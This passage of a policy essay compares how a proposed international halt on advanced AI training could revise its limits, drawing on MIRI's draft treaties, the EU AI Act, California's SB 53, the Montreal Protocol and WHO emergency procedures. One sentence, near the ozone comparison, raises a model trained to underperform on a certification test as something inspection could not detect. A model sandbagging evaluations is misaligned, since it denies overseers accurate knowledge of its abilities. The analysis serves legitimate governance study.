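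Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The same problem applies to a generality trigger. A test battery measures a finished system, so if a single large training run takes a model from well below the threshold to well above it, certification comes too late to prevent that system from being built. An annex could reduce this problem by listing a computation limit alongside the test scores.

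The computation limit would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the technical staff would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years to hold ability constant. After a little over four years, the limit would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the drafts begin to require monitoring. Some savings arrive all at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold. Both drafts restrict research into better algorithms to slow this process, and both let the technical staff test newly trained models to see whether the limits still make sense.

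Miotti (2023) recognised the same problem in an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, but left most of the procedure unspecified. His treaty would ban AGI and superintelligence by name and set a separate moratorium at 10²⁴ FLOP. It describes that figure as an imperfect proxy and requires the parties to review it in Geneva at least once a year. It has no voting rule for changing the figure, and it assigns later adjustments to an agency that the parties would still have to negotiate.

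### The thirty-day rule

The two MIRI drafts do have a procedure for revising limits. Suppose researchers discover a training method that achieves the same ability with a tenth of the computation. On 1 March the Director-General, who also leads the technical staff in these drafts, cuts the main limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Both drafts allow this immediately and without a vote if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lasts only 30 days. To keep it after 31 March, the Director-General needs the approval of an Executive Council, which is very different in the two drafts.

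In the online draft, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect for two-year terms. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides, and no member has a veto. The chemical convention's conference also waits 24 hours for consensus, but then needs a two-thirds majority. In the November 2025 paper, the council initially consists of the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical staff's decisions.

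| Position on 31 March | Online draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Eight members approve, including China; seven oppose, including the United States | New limit stays | Old limit returns |
| The United States, China and four others approve; nine oppose | Old limit returns | New limit stays, since only the first two have a vote |
| Seven approve, seven oppose, one is absent | Old limit returns | Depends on the United States and China |
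| Nine would approve; six stay away | Old limit returns, because ten members make a quorum | Depends on the United States and China |
| The council does not decide | Old limit returns | Old limit returns |

The fourth row looks like a drafting error, because six opponents would lose by nine votes to six if they attended but would win if they stayed away.

In both drafts, deadlock over an emergency change restores the old limit. An emergency change will nearly always tighten the limit, so deadlock favours whoever wants to keep training. In a treaty with a generality trigger, the same rule could reinstate a test battery that the experts had just found broken, and the halt might then never start. Negotiators may still prefer this default, since the alternative would let one official impose a lasting restriction that no government had approved.

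Neither draft says whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on 1 April. The United States or China could veto it under the paper. Under the online draft, the Director-General might try to renew the limit month after month against the wishes of eight members, because removing the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority.

A second control in the paper makes its deadlock less permissive than it appears in the table. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Suppose the United States blocks the lower limit and an American company then plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The run is under the restored limit, but China's inspector can still refuse to approve it. In effect, each government can hold the other's companies to a limit as low as 10²² FLOP. This protects a cautious government from a reckless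 one, but it also lets either government stop a rival's company for commercial reasons, and the other would probably do the same in return.

In the online draft, allowing one oversized run for a medical project takes two-thirds of the council, which is ten votes if everyone attends, but raising the limit for everybody takes only eight. Members who could not win an exemption for a favoured project could therefore allow it by raising the general limit, which would be much more dangerous. This is probably an oversight, since the draft says it was written by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it calls many of its numbers guesses. A government that wanted a higher limit would still find the gap quickly.

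The paper is also ambiguous about non-emergency changes. Article III has the technical body "propose" new definitions, while Article XIV allows it to "change" them subject to a veto. If the council does nothing, a new definition fails under the first reading but stands under the second. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of the agreement from 2026, gives the second reading. Negotiators should settle this explicitly, because a government may do nothing to avoid defending a position in public.

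### Who can amend the prohibition

The main text is supposed to be harder to change than the numbers, and in the chemical convention it clearly is. One-third of the parties must support an amendment conference. At the conference, a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The amendment then binds all the parties, including those that abstained. This keeps every state under the same test, but it gives each of the 193 parties a veto.

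The online draft follows the same pattern but also allows approval by silence. Amendments need the acceptance of every party, but a proposal that the Executive Council recommends counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The chemical convention uses this procedure for its annexes, whereas the draft would apply it to the prohibition itself. A state could therefore be bound by a new definition of superintelligence that its parliament had never debated. Small foreign ministries might miss a deadline that large states would watch closely.

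Under the paper's proposal, only the Executive Council can make amendments, which take effect when its members reach consensus. Other parties may send recommendations, but the council is free to ignore them. Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible involved in changes so that the agreement can respond quickly, and they argue that requiring consensus makes it resilient to short-term pressure to weaken the rules.

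That argument holds when only one of the two governments wants to weaken them. If both Washington and Beijing do, perhaps because an AI boom is supporting both economies, they can rewrite the agreement's purpose as easily as they can approve a new FLOP limit. The other parties cannot change the purpose at all. A party that objected could leave, but only after giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters of AI chips. Expanding the council would make the purpose harder to change, but it would also make emergency changes easier to block, because each new member could veto both.

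It is also unclear whether the technical body could change the definition of superintelligence. The body may alter "specific definitions", and the articles that the paper lists as examples do not include Article I, which contains the prohibition. Since these are only examples, a lawyer could argue either way. A generality treaty with the same gap might allow its most important term to be redefined through the easier procedure.

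### Criticism of the delegation

When MIRI's team announced the paper online, one reader asked whether Article VIII, which leaves much of the boundary of restricted research to the technical body, amounted to a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and bans it. The reader saw no better option but expected the committee to go wrong. Many people would press it to restrict less, and it could easily pass off a useless boundary as a good one. The reader asked for examples of bodies that had made good policy on such an unclear matter under similar pressure. A team member replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might make that their next project.

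The objection is strong, and the council's veto does not answer it. A veto lets the United States or China overrule the technical body, but both governments will hear from the same kinds of companies and may welcome a weak boundary. The reader also suggested some firmer rules, such as banning any system that a team of testers could get to perform several unrelated tasks. This small generality test would leave the committee less room to rationalise. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much help the testers could give the system, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much that help can matter.

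Another reader doubted that a superpower would give a body authority that it could never take back. The team replied that it had in mind leaders who were already alarmed about superintelligence, and that states outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips or risk disruption of their AI projects. The objection is stronger against the online draft, in which eight votes could change the limit over American and Chinese opposition. The paper moves away from a highly centralised authority, and a veto over each change makes the loss of control much smaller. But the veto also means that a correction depends on the consent of the two governments with the most to lose from it.

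### The European Union's moving frontier

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already divides a definition of generality between fixed text and revisable numbers. It regulates "general-purpose" models, defined as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act imposes duties on developers and does not halt training, but its drafters also had to decide who controls the definition.

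The Act's binding articles set no numerical threshold for significant generality. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, suggests that models qualify if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and were trained on a large amount of data. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted on guidelines that would instead have used 10²² FLOP of training computation as an indication. The final guidelines in July used 10²³, together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission therefore raised its working threshold tenfold in three months through interpretation, without amending the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject them, but a company planning a model would be unwise to ignore them.

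Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 gives two ways into this category. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below that figure, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
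- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results, including autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Developers can challenge the presumption, unlike the one in the MIRI drafts. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 52, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can also ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. When a regulator wants safety reports, a wrong decision in either direction does fairly little harm. Both errors would do much more harm if the decision triggered a halt, and an appeal would be far more valuable to a company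 that could keep training until the Commission had decided.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a measure that changes secondary parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change binds companies throughout the EU, and no national parliament has to ratify it. The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

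This procedure is quicker than the chemical convention's and has a clearer check on the executive, but the instruction to the Commission is less clear. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Cheaper hardware brings many more companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to regulate only the leaders. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The Commission could therefore cite the state of the art either to raise the figure under pressure from industry or to lower it out of concern for safety. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have postponed duties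 for high-risk AI systems but contained no new figure for Article 51.

The definition of "high-impact capabilities" would suit a halt treaty less well. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever the leading models improve. That works for a law meant to put extra duties on the leading developers. Under a halt, though, a developer just behind the leader could exceed today's level of danger without ever meeting the definition.

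Outside experts have a limited role. Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel's members must be independent of AI developers, and an alert must give reasons. But the Commission decides whether to designate the model, and it can also act without an alert. If an alert becomes known, it can embarrass the Commission for not acting, but the experts cannot certify anything themselves. A treaty could give its experts the same role, but it would then need a decision-maker as separate from the competing developers as the Commission is. A council of the United States and China would lack that separation.

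### California's yearly recommendation

California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change the definitions in SB 53, a law on transparency by frontier AI developers that took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 covers models that developers design for general output and train with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update these definitions, but the department cannot change them itself, even temporarily.

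An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by letting a state agency set the computation threshold by regulation from 2027, with the original figure in force until the agency acted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting more to its reliance on model size than to who could revise the number. He argued that a small specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. SB 53 is open to the same objection and has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model. If a company builds a dangerously capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it will not count as a "frontier model" until the legislature changes the definition.

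SB 53 specifies what the department must consider, and a treaty could borrow that list almost unchanged. The department must look at thresholds in federal law and international standards and take advice from academics, industry and others. It should also favour definitions that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A FLOP limit does well on all three counts. A test battery for generality does badly on the first, since nobody can run it before the model exists, and the dispute over harnesses shows that it is not simple either. An expert body applying these criteria to a generality trigger would be under constant pressure to replace the test of generality with a count of computation, which is easier to measure but a weaker guide to what the system can do.

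Neither law shows that rival states would accept such arrangements. The Commission and the California legislature can impose a new threshold on companies that oppose it. An international body can impose one on a state that opposes it only if that state has agreed beforehand to be bound by a vote, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer have done for some of their limits.

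## Changing limits by vote under the Montreal Protocol

States gave this kind of advance consent when they joined the Montreal Protocol. The 1987 treaty limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where the gas absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The treaty has 198 parties, practically every state in the world. A meeting of the parties can change many of its limits by a two-thirds vote. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds all parties without ratification by their parliaments, and no party can opt out, even if it voted against the change.

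### From proposal to binding limit

Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years. Three expert panels advise them by assessing the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of losing it, and the technology and cost of replacing the controlled chemicals. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments, but the panels have no vote and cannot block a change.

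Article 2(9) sets out the rest of the procedure. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. At the meeting, the parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, then notifies every party. The change takes effect six months after the notice, unless the parties have chosen another date. A government that does not accept the result can leave the treaty, but it must give a year's notice.

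In 1995, changing limits this way took at least 14 months. The parties were due to meet in Vienna on 5 December, so the secretariat had to circulate proposals by early June. The parties adopted a set of adjustments on 7 December. According to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), notice of the adjustments followed on 5 February 1996, and most of them took effect on 5 August. The parties chose a later date, 1 January 1997, for their changes on methyl bromide, a pesticide.

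### From 3.1 to 2.8 per cent

One of the 1995 adjustments tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone much less than CFCs do and which many firms adopted as a substitute. From 1996, a developed country could consume as much in HCFCs as it had in 1989, plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption to make room for firms that were switching. The adjustment lowered that percentage by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight".

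The treaty counts each chemical in tonnes multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage that a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has a potential of 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 55. Take a country that consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 1989:

- Old limit: 3.1% × 100,000 + 1,000 = 4,100 weighted tonnes
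- New limit: 2.8% × 100,000 + 1,000 = 3,800 weighted tonnes

The change lowered this country's limit by about 7%, or nearly 5,500 actual tonnes a year if all its HCFCs were HCFC-22. Later limits were percentages of the same sum, so they fell too. The limit for 2004, at 65% of the sum, fell from 2,665 weighted tonnes to 2,470.

The parties can also adjust the chemicals' ozone-depleting potentials as the science improves. In 1995 they reduced the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. The amount each country could use stayed the same, because its limit was a percentage of its own methyl bromide use in 1991. A country that used 1,000 tonnes that year had a baseline of 700 weighted tonnes before the correction and 600 after it, but a 25% cut left it with 750 actual tonnes either way.

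The HCFC limit is less stable, because part of it comes from past consumption of a different chemical. Suppose the parties corrected the ozone-depleting potential of HCFC-22 from 0.055 to 0.04. The example country's limit would fall to about 3,527 weighted tonnes, but each tonne of gas would count for less, so the country could use about 88,200 actual tonnes instead of 69,100, an increase of 28%. Anyone who revises a measure therefore has to check how the change affects the limits that depend on it.

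### Whose majority

The voting rule was different in 1987. The two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few industrial economies that together used more than half could block any adjustment. An amendment that the parties agreed in London in 1990 deleted this condition. As UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) records, the parties put in its place the separate majorities of developing countries and of all the others. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

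Suppose 150 parties vote, of which 100 are developing countries. An adjustment needs 100 votes under either rule. If all 50 of the other countries and 50 developing ones support it, it passes under the 1987 rule, because its supporters account for most of the consumption, but falls one developing country's vote short under the London rule. If instead 26 of the other countries and 74 developing ones support it, and together they account for 30% of consumption, it fails under the 1987 rule but passes under the London one.

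The original rule gave the most weight to the countries that used the most of the substances the treaty was meant to reduce. A country could have gained influence by using more of them. As consumption fell towards zero, the power to block changes would have passed to the countries that were slowest to stop. An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power, or by the number of frontier developers in a country, would have the same fault.

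The original 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required countries to eventually halve their CFC consumption, unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have left the cut in place, whereas under the thirty-day rule in the MIRI drafts, a deadlock over an emergency change restores the looser limit.

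Nobody knows how well the double majority would work, because the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. In November 2025 they came close to a vote on another matter, the membership of the committee that examines possible breaches. The Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate, and Russia and Czechia both nominated themselves. UNEP described a vote as "unprecedented in the 40 year history of the Montreal Protocol", and the parties postponed the decision to a special meeting in July 2026. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged compromise on adjustments, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to negotiate. Or governments may have avoided proposing anything divisive. The record fits both explanations, but a similar voting rule would help a treaty between rivals only if the first is correct.

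### What a vote cannot do

The power to adjust covers only the chemicals that the treaty already lists. Under Article 2(10), adding or removing a chemical requires an amendment and fresh ratification. This stops a majority from extending the treaty to an industry that other states never agreed to regulate, or from striking a chemical off the list.

Amendments take longer than adjustments to take effect. At the London meeting of June 1990, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, about eight months later, and the amendment in August 1992. In 1999 the parties agreed to an amendment controlling one more chemical, bromochloromethane. It took effect in 2002, according to the foreword to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

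In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali to the most recent and most far-reaching amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty. HFCs had replaced CFCs in many products as countries complied with the treaty. They do not threaten the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Most developed countries accepted a limit on HFCs that falls to 15% of their baseline by 2036. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 November 2018* (2018) counts 60 ratifications by November 2018, less than a third of the parties. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019 without China, which joined in 2021, or the United States, which joined in 2022.

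Once HFCs were on the list, the parties could adjust the limits on them by vote. The *Kigali Amendment*, as published by the UK government (2024), also allows the parties to adjust global warming potentials in the same way. These figures convert each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. States that accepted the amendment therefore agreed to new limits and to a faster way of changing them.

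Under the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. The treaty restricts trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties, which puts pressure on states that stay out. The MIRI drafts would apply similar pressure by restricting access to AI chips.

The boundary between adjusting a limit and adding a chemical is clear because a chemical has a formula, but the boundary is less sharp for a battery of tests. Raising the pass mark from 90% to 95% looks like an adjustment, and adding a persuasion test to a battery that had none looks more like listing a new chemical. Replacing a test of stored memories with one that also lets a model use an external notebook could be either. If an AI treaty borrowed this division without defining it, a government that opposed a correction would say that the change needed an amendment,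 and could then decline to ratify that amendment.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat's list, contains adjustments from seven meetings:

| Meeting | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons, which are fire-fighting gases, to end by 2000 in developed countries; the 1987 text had only halved CFCs and frozen halons | Tighter |
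| Copenhagen, 1992 | Developed countries' deadlines brought forward, to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs | Tighter |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFC figure cut from 3.1% to 2.8%; methyl bromide to end by 2010 in developed countries, except for critical agricultural uses; HCFCs to end by 2040 in developing ones | Tighter |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide deadline moved from 2010 to 2005; exemption widened from "critical agricultural uses" to "critical uses" | Tighter, with a wider exemption |
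| Beijing, 1999 | Falling limits on what producers could still make for developing countries' basic needs | Tighter |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC cuts brought forward, with developing countries' main deadline moved from 2040 to 2030 | Tighter |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses of HCFCs, and a new exemption for essential uses | Looser |

The parties have used the power to loosen a control, though rarely. The rules before 2018 allowed developed countries to consume up to 0.5% of their HCFC baseline each year between 2020 and 2030, but only to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. In 2018, the Quito adjustment also allowed them to use HCFCs to service existing fire-protection equipment, make rocket engines and treat burns. The total stayed at 0.5%, which is 19 weighted tonnes a year for the country in the earlier example. The essential-use exemption has no such ceiling, but the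 parties must approve each use.

This loosening looks reasonable because the change was narrow and the parties had scheduled the review long before they knew its result. According to UNEP's *Decision XXX/2*, they had agreed in 2007 to consider such exemptions by 2015, and the technology panel reported in 2018 that some users still needed the chemicals. The parties also asked the panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on whether alternatives had appeared.

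The protocol's record offers only limited reassurance for a halt. Nothing in Article 2(9) prevents a two-thirds majority from postponing every deadline. But for most of the chemicals, the parties tightened the limits as substitutes became available, so earlier deadlines cost producers and users less than they had feared. A halt, by contrast, would probably cost frontier AI developers more as their systems became more valuable.

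### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The parties had much more difficulty with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting, because it had no comparable substitute for many crops. The 1997 adjustment required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for critical uses that the parties agreed on. The limit also excludes gas used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment.

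The parties grant critical-use exemptions by an ordinary decision, without going through Article 2(9). Under criteria they agreed on in 1997, users must first take all technically and economically feasible steps to reduce their need, and a country can allow new production only if existing stocks are insufficient.

The first American exemption for methyl bromide led to a court case, and the judges' opinions in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph and Edwards, 2006) describe how it was granted. In May 2002, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited farmers and other users to apply. In February 2003, the United States asked the parties for about 10,000 tonnes to cover 16 uses. A technical committee on methyl bromide and the treaty's technology panel evaluated the request and made a recommendation, but the parties had to decide. They deadlocked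 in November and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004. At that meeting, they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported and 1,283 had to come from stocks.

The EPA puts American consumption of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline year, at about 25,500 tonnes. The 7,659 tonnes of new supply allowed in 2005, the first year of the ban, was 30% of that, the same limit the treaty had set for 2003 and 2004. Evidence also suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the whole allowance for 2005, in which case farmers might have needed no new production. The EPA would not disclose the size of the stocks while a lawsuit over their confidentiality continued.

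Yearly review eventually shrank the exemptions, but it took well over a decade. By 2018, the parties were approving them only for Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa, and strawberry growers accounted for much of what remained. Under a training halt, a comparable exemption for "critical" training runs could make the first years of the halt meaningless. Developers would supply most of the evidence of need, as farmers did, and a government could plausibly describe medical research or military defence as critical.

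### Whether later decisions bind in American law

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA over the 2005 exemption. It argued that the agency had broken the parties' decisions by allowing the maximum new production without subtracting the stocks, letting non-critical users draw on those stocks, and not checking whether 8,942 tonnes was the minimum that users needed.

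In August 2006, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim without deciding whether the agency had followed the decisions. Judge Randolph, writing for the court, held that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the treaty, and that federal courts could not enforce them. The treaty provides only that the parties will decide which uses are critical and how much to permit. Randolph called this an "agreement to agree". In his view, the decisions supplied details that the treaty lacked rather than interpreting unclear words in it.

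Randolph also thought that treating the decisions as law would raise a constitutional problem, because either Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or the parties would have amended a treaty without the Senate's consent. He imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, followed by a meeting at which officials agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He wrote that nobody would think this agreement had changed American law. He read the decisions as political commitments that governments enforce by negotiation, so he did not have to decide the constitutional question.

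The ruling does not apply to adjustments. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, so Congress accepted them in advance. Both sides in the case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. But Congress can limit its acceptance. In 1998 it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October that year. If the parties had later moved the deadline earlier, the United States would have been bound internationally to meet it, but the EPA would have lacked the power to comply.

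Some lawyers doubted the court's description of the decisions. The title of Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post from the following week, includes the question of whether such decisions are "really only political commitments". A court can refuse to enforce an obligation that the state still owes to other states, so the ruling does not settle how far the decisions bind the United States internationally. The other parties did not pursue this question, and they approved the American exemptions for 2006 without using the treaty's non-compliance procedure.

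The distinction would matter a great deal in a halt. Suppose a treaty says that training must stop when a system passes "a test to be agreed by the parties", and the parties later agree on a test battery. On Randolph's reasoning, an American court could treat the battery as a political commitment, and a company whose system passed it could keep training unless Congress or an agency with the necessary authority stopped it. To avoid this, the drafters could put the first battery in the treaty, state that later adjustments are binding, and require each party to accept those adjustments in its own law before the treaty takes effect. Even then, someone would probably challenge the American statute accepting them on the constitutional grounds that Randolph left undecided.

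### Applying the procedure to a test of generality

An AI treaty could copy the Protocol's advance-consent provision almost word for word. If the parties corrected a test battery by adjustment, the new version would bind the United States and China on the same day, without either having to ratify it first. Requiring a majority in each of two groups with different interests could also stop either group from changing the test alone.

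Experts advising on AI would have a harder task than those advising on ozone. Ozone-depleting potential is a physical quantity, and scientists in different countries can estimate it from the same chemistry. When they disagree, they disagree about the size of one effect. The opinion in the NRDC case, for example, gives methyl bromide a potential between 0.38 and 0.60, whereas the treaty uses 0.6. AI researchers can agree on GPT-6 Astra's scores and still disagree about how general it is, so a panel advising on the battery would partly be advising the parties on what to fear.

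The methyl bromide correction suggests that the parties could set the threshold as a percentage of what skilled people score on the same tasks. If the experts later found errors in the answer key, they would rescore both the people and the AI systems, and the threshold would move with the correction. This would work only if people had taken the corrected test under comparable conditions. It would not help if the parties switched to a different kind of task, for the same reason that the HCFC limit is sensitive to a change in one chemical's ozone-depleting potential.

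Ozone negotiators can also check compliance without relying on anyone's honesty, because scientists can measure the gases in the air. At the 2018 meeting, the scientific panel reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, years after all countries were supposed to have stopped producing it for ordinary uses. No comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run, or a model that its developer had trained to underperform on the test.

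The comparison is weaker still because CFCs were easier to replace than the most capable AI systems would be. Refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals and sell much the same product, and a fund financed by richer countries helped developing ones to switch. Some customers of a halted AI company could use smaller or more specialised models, but a weaker system would not give a government the military or economic advantage it wanted from the most capable one. Methyl bromide is therefore a better precedent than CFCs for the pressure a halt would face. Exemptions for methyl bromide cancelled most of the first year's cut.

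The procedure is also slow. If a party had proposed correcting an AI test in March 2026 and the process had taken as long as in 1995, the new test would have applied from May 2027, 14 months later. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 took only the first six of those months. Article 2(9) lets the parties shorten the delay after a decision by choosing another starting date, but it makes no exception to the six months' notice required before the meeting.

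## Declaring an emergency on expert advice at the World Health Organization

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a global emergency within days, whereas the ozone parties need more than a year to change a limit. The criteria are already in a treaty, the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and had 196 parties in 2024, so the Director-General only has to decide whether an outbreak meets them. States keep the power to revise the criteria. The Regulations contain little about who interprets them, so that power has mostly gone to the Director-General and the experts who advise on each outbreak.

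### From a local outbreak to a global declaration

The trigger is a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths.

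The state where the outbreak occurs has to assess it first. Its officials ask whether the impact on health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether the disease could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two questions, they must notify WHO within 24 hours. They must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, after a single case.

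Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes there is an emergency must consult the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General can declare one and then ask an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they have not agreed after 48 hours, the committee must first advise on whether the event qualifies. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster of experts. According to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the latest changes to the Regulations, the members should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its views to the committee but may not seek to postpone the meeting. Under Article 49, the committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

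Suppose an AI treaty copied this procedure and an American model appeared to meet its trigger. The United States would have a day to report its assessment and two more to discuss it with the Director-General, and an American nominee would sit on any committee that met afterwards. The process could take less than a week. But the first deadline is counted from when the United States makes its assessment, so the government could gain time by assessing slowly.

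A declaration has fairly mild legal effects. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, but the Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, WHO advised against general travel bans, but Australia and Canada still stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries, and WHO had no power to penalise them.

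### Committees that weighed the consequences

| Outbreak | Committee meeting | Committee's view | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 6–7 August 2014 | Unanimously for an emergency | Declared on 8 August |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019 | Against, each time | Not declared |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | For | Declared the same day |
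| COVID-19 | 22–23 January 2020 | Split almost evenly | Not declared |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | For | Declared the same day |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | 11 against, 3 for | Not declared |
| Mpox | 21 July 2022 | 9 against, 6 for | Declared on 23 July |

The 2014 vote was unanimous, but it came after a long delay. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea in March, and by the end of that month the disease had crossed a border, with cases confirmed in Liberia. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene a committee until August, when countries had reported 932 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents from June in which senior WHO staff worried that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. Experts cannot correct such a delay if they meet only when the Director-General calls them.

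In June 2019, by contrast, the experts themselves advised against declaring an emergency, just after infected travellers had carried Ebola from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into Uganda. The committee accepted that the event was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but judged that formal recommendations would not improve the response. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that there was little to gain and potentially a lot to lose, since neighbours might close borders or restrict trade. The committee changed its advice a month later, after a case in Goma, a large Congolese city on the Rwandan border. The written criteria do not explain this change very well, because the June cases had involved actual international spread and the Goma case only the threat of it.

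The test in the definition is whether an event needs a coordinated response, but the June committee came close to judging whether a declaration would do any good. A government adviser could reasonably consider that, but it makes the finding depend on how other countries are expected to react. Experts certifying whether an AI system is general enough to trigger a halt could make the same substitution if they thought a halt would be ruinous or that states would ignore it.

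The COVID-19 committee met on 22 January 2020 and heard officials from China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea describe the situation in their countries. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and the published statement refers to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed the committee's advice to wait. Over the next week the number of confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700.

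In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. Declaring the emergency a week earlier might therefore have helped less than it seems.

### Overruling the committee on mpox

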